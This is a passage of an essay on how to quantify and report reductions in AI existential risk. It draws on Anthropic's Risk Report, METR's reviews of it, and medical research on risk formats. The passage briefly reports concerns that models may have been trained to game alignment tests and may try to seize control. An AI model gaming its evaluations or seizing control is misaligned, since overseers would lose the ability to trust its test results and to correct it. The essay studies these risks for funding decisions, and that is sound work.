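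Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, argues that extinction probabilities sound scientific but have no data behind them. Her example is an estimate by Anthropic's head of alignment science, who put the chance of AI killing everyone at more than 10% "within the next decade". She then restates this as the chance that AI will destroy us by 2030, about six years earlier than he said. Her complaint about the evidence is fair, but a funder who rejects all estimates still has to decide how much to spend.

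### From "low" to a number

Studying particular AI systems in detail has not yet produced a usable probability either. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes likelihoods in words. In a section on misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend), it calls severe and pervasive unknown misalignment "very unlikely", and catastrophic harm from such misalignment "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

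Readers could turn these words into very different numbers. If "very unlikely" means 1% to 10%, and "somewhat likely" means 50% to 80%, the chance that such misalignment exists and nothing mitigates the harm is between 0.2% and 5%. That is a 25-fold range, wider than the range of AI risk in the opening example. These figures are not Anthropic's, and even unmitigated misalignment might not cause a catastrophe.

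METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

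Their reason for agreeing that the risk is low affects how to score a project. If the risk is low because current models have limited ability, better safeguards may remove very little risk today and much more once models improve. Neither a proportional reduction nor a number of percentage points estimated for current models would then apply to later ones.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, but better access did not settle such questions. METR also saw extensive private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence Anthropic withheld from the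 public had several plausible interpretations.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) calls the science of losing control of AI "nascent", with no settled way to measure whether a system would try to seize control. Companies report how models do on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models to game them. She thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months. Estimates for a whole century depend on much more guesswork.

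### Counting only what people can check

One response is to score only extinction, or a stated loss of population such as the death of 10% of humanity, so that forecasters could at least agree on what they were predicting. There is little evidence about which political or technological changes would permanently lower the future's value, so it may never be possible to show that a project prevented such a change. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* points out that people have only ever guessed how much a cut in near-term extinction risk adds to the future's value.

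The reply is that leaving a quantity out of a score sets it to zero, which is also a guess, and more extreme than most people's. NunoSempere considered only extinction for simplicity, but noted that many of the same points apply to existential risks such as stable dictatorships.

A clear definition doesn't let anyone check a project's effect. People can see whether a catastrophe has happened, but not whether a project lowered its probability from 5% to 4.9%. A safe century is weak evidence about the starting risk, because it would happen 95% of the time with a 5% risk and 99% of the time with a 1% risk.

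A funder can keep the clearly defined estimate separate from the more speculative one. Suppose a project lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills 10% of people by 0.1 percentage points, and such a catastrophe would destroy between 1% and 50% of the future's value. The project is then worth as much as removing 0.001 to 0.05 percentage points of extinction risk. Someone who rejects the 1% to 50% range can still use the 0.1-point estimate.

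### Evidence from medicine

Readers who accept the same numbers may judge them differently depending on the format. Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information*, a 2011 review by Akl and colleagues, covers 35 studies of this problem. The studies tested relative reductions, absolute reductions and the number needed to treat. If a drug lowers the three-year risk of a hip fracture from 10% to 5%, the number needed to treat is 20, because doctors must treat 20 patients to prevent one fracture.

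The table gives the average difference in readers' responses, measured in standard deviations so that studies can be combined. Positive numbers mean the result was higher for the format named before "instead of".

| Format | Understanding | Perceived size of benefit | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative instead of absolute | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Relative instead of number needed to treat | 0.73 | 1.15 | 0.65 |
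| Absolute instead of number needed to treat | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.05 |

Readers perceived relative reductions as larger than absolute ones and found them more persuasive, although there was no clear difference in how well they understood the two. Health professionals responded much as patients and other consumers did. None of the studies involved policymakers or measured what people went on to do, so the effect on real decisions is uncertain.

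Advertisers seem to prefer the more persuasive format. *Quality of Pharmaceutical Advertisements in Medical Journals*, a 2009 review, describes a Canadian study of 22 advertisements reporting changes in patients' outcomes. Half gave a relative reduction and none gave an absolute one. An organisation that works on asteroids has a similar incentive to say it would halve the risk rather than remove half a microdoom.

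Akl and colleagues saw strong logical arguments against reporting only relative figures, because those figures don't allow a fair comparison of benefits and harms. For example, suppose a project cuts one risk from 0.1% to 0.05% and raises another from 20% to 20.2%. In relative terms, the benefit is 50 times as large as the harm (a 50% reduction against a 1% increase), but the project removes only 0.05 percentage points of risk and adds 0.2.

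Later medical guidance recommends giving both kinds of figure. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, a 2021 tutorial, notes that the CONSORT guidelines for reporting clinical trials call for both relative and absolute measures. *Measures of frequency and effect in clinical research*, from 2023, explains that readers need the absolute risks to interpret a relative risk.

Shulman and Thornley's claim that their package would prevent a catastrophe in one of every thousand worlds is a kind of number needed to treat. The medical results suggest that readers may find this harder to understand than "0.1 percentage points" and may think the benefit is smaller. But forecasters of existential risk have to guess the starting risk, which medical researchers can measure. Better wording also may not be enough, since showing people the survival gain in the allocation experiments did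 not improve their choices.

### What to state with a score

To check a score or convert it into another, a reader needs the starting risk, the deadline, the outcome counted, the other risks assumed and the range of uncertainty. With an invented range, a statement about the running example might read:

> The project lowers the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe before 2100 from 20% to 19%. The 90% range for the reduction is 0.2 to 2 percentage points. An existential catastrophe means human extinction or a permanent loss of at least 90% of the future's expected value. We assume an independent 5% risk from other sources, so total risk falls from 24% to 23.05%.

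A reader can calculate the relative reduction and the survival gain from this. Calculating the fraction of future value also requires an estimate of *F*, with its own range, and an estimate of how much value would remain after a catastrophe.

The statement should also make clear which number the estimator started from, because a reader who thinks the AI risk is 2% instead of 20% needs to know this to adjust the score. If the estimator judged that the project would remove 5% of whatever risk there is, the reduction falls from 1 percentage point to 0.1. If the estimator judged that the project would prevent one particular accident with a 1% chance of happening, and the reader accepts that estimate, the reduction is still 1 percentage point, which is half of the 2% risk.
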